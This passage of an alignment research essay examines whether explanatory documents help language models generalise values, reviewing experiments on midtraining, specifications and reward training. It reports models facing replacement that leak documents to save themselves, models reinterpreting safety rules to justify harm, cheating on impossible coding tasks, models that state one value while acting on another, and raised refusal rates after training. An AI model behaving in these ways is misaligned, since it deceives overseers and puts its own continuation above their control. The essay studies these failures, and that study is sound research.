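The compression explanation depends on the documents, because cheese preferences alone give a model little reason to learn a general value. Suppose the conversations cover 40 cheeses, each of which the assistant either likes or dislikes. Listing the answers takes 40 bits, however many conversations repeat them. A principle about affordability would give a shorter description only if the model could specify it, and work out which cheeses are affordable, in fewer than 40 bits. Documents that already connect affordability with cheese might make that possible.

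A shifted prior offers a simpler explanation, in which reading about a pro-America assistant makes the model more pro-America and the cheese is almost irrelevant. To separate the two, researchers need to know whether the documents and the cheese training do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, express this as

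interaction = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T measures how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose a model chooses the pro-America answer 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with cheese only, 55% with documents only and 80% with both. The interaction is 80 − 50 − 55 + 40 = 15 percentage points. If the effects simply added up, it would be zero.

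Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. Of the twelve interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect also varied within models. In Llama it was +0.160 for America and −0.040 for affordability, while in Mistral's Nemo it was +0.010 for America and +0.199 for affordability. Three models were more pro-America after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese data.

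So the documents often shift a model's values directly, and only sometimes change what it learns from the cheese training. The compression explanation predicts the second effect, but the evidence for that effect is weaker than the original experiment suggests. But Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and ran each condition once, while Li and colleagues ran theirs four times.

The wording of the documents seems to matter too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents in this work had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough. This counts against a simple version of the shifted prior, in which a model only learns which traits tend to occur together. It fits the compression explanation better, because a preference that follows from a value does not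 have to be specified separately.

The compassion documents of Brazilek and Tidmarsh are a partial counterexample. The researchers deliberately left out moral instruction and showed concern for animals alongside good results in many fields, and training on the documents still raised the model's score. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents that linked good behaviour in one respect to good behaviour in others, but got better results from open-ended discussion of the constitution and from imitations of ordinary internet text.

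### How much data the documents save

Li and colleagues also tested their method on situations like the one with Kyle, in which a model working as an email agent discovers that it may be replaced. Their specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained the models first on documents about the specification, then on short conversations in which the assistant followed it.

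| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% misaligned | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on both documents and conversations worked much better than training on either alone. Models trained on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also did better than models trained only on conversations that included reasoning. Practice at reasoning in conversation is therefore not the whole explanation, although the documents could also have taught the models how to argue about such situations.

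Baines and colleagues tested the released models and confirmed the large effect in Qwen2.5, where adding the documents to conversations with reasoning lowered the rate from 47.9% to 3.3%. In Qwen3, the same addition lowered the rate only from 14.0% to 10.7%.

Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of about 40 in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the factor was about 60 for conversations without written reasoning and 10 for conversations with it. These reductions do not count the documents themselves. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment rate was close to zero with or without the documents.

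A description-length account predicts both the reduction in examples needed and the convergence between the models. If documents shorten the description of a principle by a fixed number of bits, they make a large difference when there are few examples and very little when there are many. But any head start could produce the same pattern. The test also can't distinguish between the models once both score near zero, and each point on the curves comes from a single training run.

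### Rules, subrules and explained values

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules in such specifications, while Anthropic relies more on values and judgement. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three yielded the same amount of training text.

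Both additions lowered misalignment compared with the rules alone. The explanations were better at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explained values | 2% | 0% |

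A model might, for instance, cite a rule about preventing harm to justify leaking documents to stop its replacement. The rule alone fits several purposes, including a self-serving one. Explaining the rule's purpose excludes the self-serving reading in every case, while adding subrules excludes only the misreadings their author thought of. The compression explanation therefore predicts that explained values will work better than subrules in unforeseen cases, as long as the model can work out what the values require.

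This comparison accounts for coverage better than most. The subrules helped, so explicit instructions about more situations do matter. But coverage doesn't explain the difference in policy misuse, because if it were all that mattered, the subrules should have done at least as well as the explanations.

The result could have other explanations. The models trained on responses with written reasoning based on their own specification, so those with explained values also practised citing them. This practice should most affect what a model writes in its reasoning, and policy misuse is a feature of that reasoning. The specifications were equally long in tokens, but token count is a poor measure of how many bits each one added for a model that already knew a great deal about ethics. The explanations may have been much easier or much harder to predict than an equally long list of subrules.

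### What a few conflicting examples can undo

Developers cannot keep every training example consistent with their principles. Baines and colleagues studied what happens when a few examples conflict with those principles, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models first trained on documents about AIs that follow the Qalvori Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and taking turns, and others on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice of crew.

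When following the Charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had read about the Charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about cost. As with the cheese, the documents determined what the model learned from identical examples.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones where the rules disagreed and the approved answer contradicted the documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. The model that had read about cost made the cheapest choice 46% of the time, down from 92%.

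Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining is fragile, but a good compressor would also have switched from the Charter to the cheapest crew. With the 164 new examples, "choose the cheapest crew" still gives the right answer in every training case. "Follow the Charter" now has 164 exceptions, and specifying which of the 8,192 examples they are takes about 1,155 bits. The price rule almost certainly takes fewer bits than that to describe. The smaller change in the other model also makes sense, because the Charter is longer than the price rule and that model had not been trained on text about it.

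Any learner that weighs evidence would respond similarly, so the result does not favour compression over a shifted prior. But it shows that a reason learned from documents does little to stop a model from adopting another principle once the examples consistently point to it.

The models that had switched to the cheapest crew described and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew. A developer who only asked these models about their values would not have noticed the change.

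Conflicting examples also weakened the training against misalignment. In Qwen2.5, making 2% of the examples contradict the specification raised the misalignment rate from 6% to 31% with the documents, and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents kept the rate lower with or without conflicting examples, but did not reduce the increase those examples caused.

In another experiment, the models read about all seven clauses of the Charter but saw assignments that depended on only five. On assignments that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time if it had read about the Charter and 19% if it had not. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models gained less when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples.

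This result counts against the hope that documents can replace demonstrations, but it is a weak test of learning from principles because the Charter's rules are largely arbitrary. A model that understands why qualifications matter cannot deduce that, among crews with equal claims, the one with more recorded deferrals goes first. Baines and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an invented programming language, whose rules were also largely arbitrary. In most of those runs, training on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the others. The compression explanation predicts transfer between rules when one principle implies them, or when the model treats "follow the whole Charter" as a single short instruction, which these models learned only partly, if at all.

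### Rewarding good behaviour without written reasons

Training on behaviour can also generalise widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI models on a data mixture that was 5% difficult conversations. The reward for these conversations depended on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation.

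The model rewarded for these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same varied conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. The wider range of situations was therefore not enough on its own to produce the improvement.

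Some of the improvement came with more caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused.

These results support the parts of the compression explanation that do not involve stated reasons. If pretraining has already made "be honest" a short description, rewards for honest medical answers could teach a model that general rule without anyone explaining why honesty matters. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly suggest that good behaviour may depend on a small number of broad traits, which they relate to research on the characters a model learns in pretraining. Across OpenAI's models, a single underlying factor accounted for 28%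 of the variation in alignment scores, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. This is evidence of a shared trait, but the factor leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The rewards also carried some information about reasons. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria, such as retracting an unsupported medical claim and separating it from better evidence. Scoring an answer against several such criteria gives the model much more information about the answer's purpose than approving the final action does. No group in the experiment received written reasons as well as these rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether adding reasons would have helped further.

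Training on behaviour alone can also teach the wrong generalisation. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. All the training requests for this trait were unclear, and the model learned to ask even when a user wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. "Always ask" is a shorter rule than "ask when the request is unclear", and both rules fit the training examples. The researchers found that mixing in ordinary training data helped with such problems. Explaining when clarification is useful might also have helped, but they did not test that separately.

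### An experiment that could separate the explanations

These studies show that reasons, documents and rewards can change how a model generalises. Compression is one possible explanation, but none of the studies measured description length. To test this explanation, researchers would have to estimate the relevant description lengths before training and use them to predict how the model will generalise.

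Researchers could start with requests for which a simple rule is usually right and a principle is nearly always right. They would train some copies of a model on examples that clearly follow the rule and others on examples that clearly follow the principle, then calculate the excess description length for each to estimate how much information the model needs to learn it. The trained copies' loss on the main training set would give the description length that remains per case. They would repeat the procedure with two starting models, one trained on documents explaining the principle and the other on equally long documents about something else.

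Suppose the rule takes 100 bits to encode and leaves 0.25 bits per case to encode separately. Suppose also that the principle takes 1,500 bits to encode without the explanatory documents, or 300 with them, and leaves 0.05 bits per case.

| Training cases | Rule | Principle, without documents | Principle, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 225 bits | 1,525 | 325 |
| 3,000 | 850 | 1,650 | 450 |
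| 15,000 | 3,850 | 2,250 | 1,050 |

By these figures, the model trained on the documents should switch from the rule to the principle at about 1,000 cases, and the other model at about 7,000. The researchers would then fine-tune both on sets of different sizes and test them on new kinds of request where the rule and the principle give different answers. With 500 cases neither model should follow the principle, with 3,000 only the one trained on the documents should, and with 15,000 both should. Marty and colleagues similarly predicted the switches between features of coloured digits. A shifted prior could also produce an advantage from the documents, but it gives no reason to expect the switches at these sizes. It should also have some effect before any fine-tuning on the cases, which the interaction formula would subtract.

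A second part of the experiment would attach reasons to the answers themselves, much like the direct test of rationales described earlier. The same writer would produce all the reasons, at equal length and quality:

- One group of models would see reasons that all follow from the principle.
- Another would see sound reasons that each appeal to a different consideration.
- A third would see the first group's reasons attached to the wrong answers.
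- A fourth would see no reasons.

If compression is the main cause, the first group should do best. If good writing or the strengthening of individual motives is the main cause, the second group should do about as well. If wider coverage is the main cause, the groups should differ little, or the second should do slightly better because its reasons mention more considerations. The researchers could measure how much depends on practised reasoning by testing every model both with and without room to write before it answers. To check the effect of format, they could present the same reasons as documents to some models and as conversations to others, with equal numbers of tokens.

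One weakness is that excess description length depends on how quickly a model learns, so a principle that is quick to learn might generalise well for a reason unrelated to its length. The researchers could therefore add a second estimate, the size of the shortest prompt or set of extra weights that makes the untrained model follow the principle. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured skills such as maths this way. If the two estimates implied different thresholds, the researchers could use the fine-tuning runs to see which one predicts the switch better.
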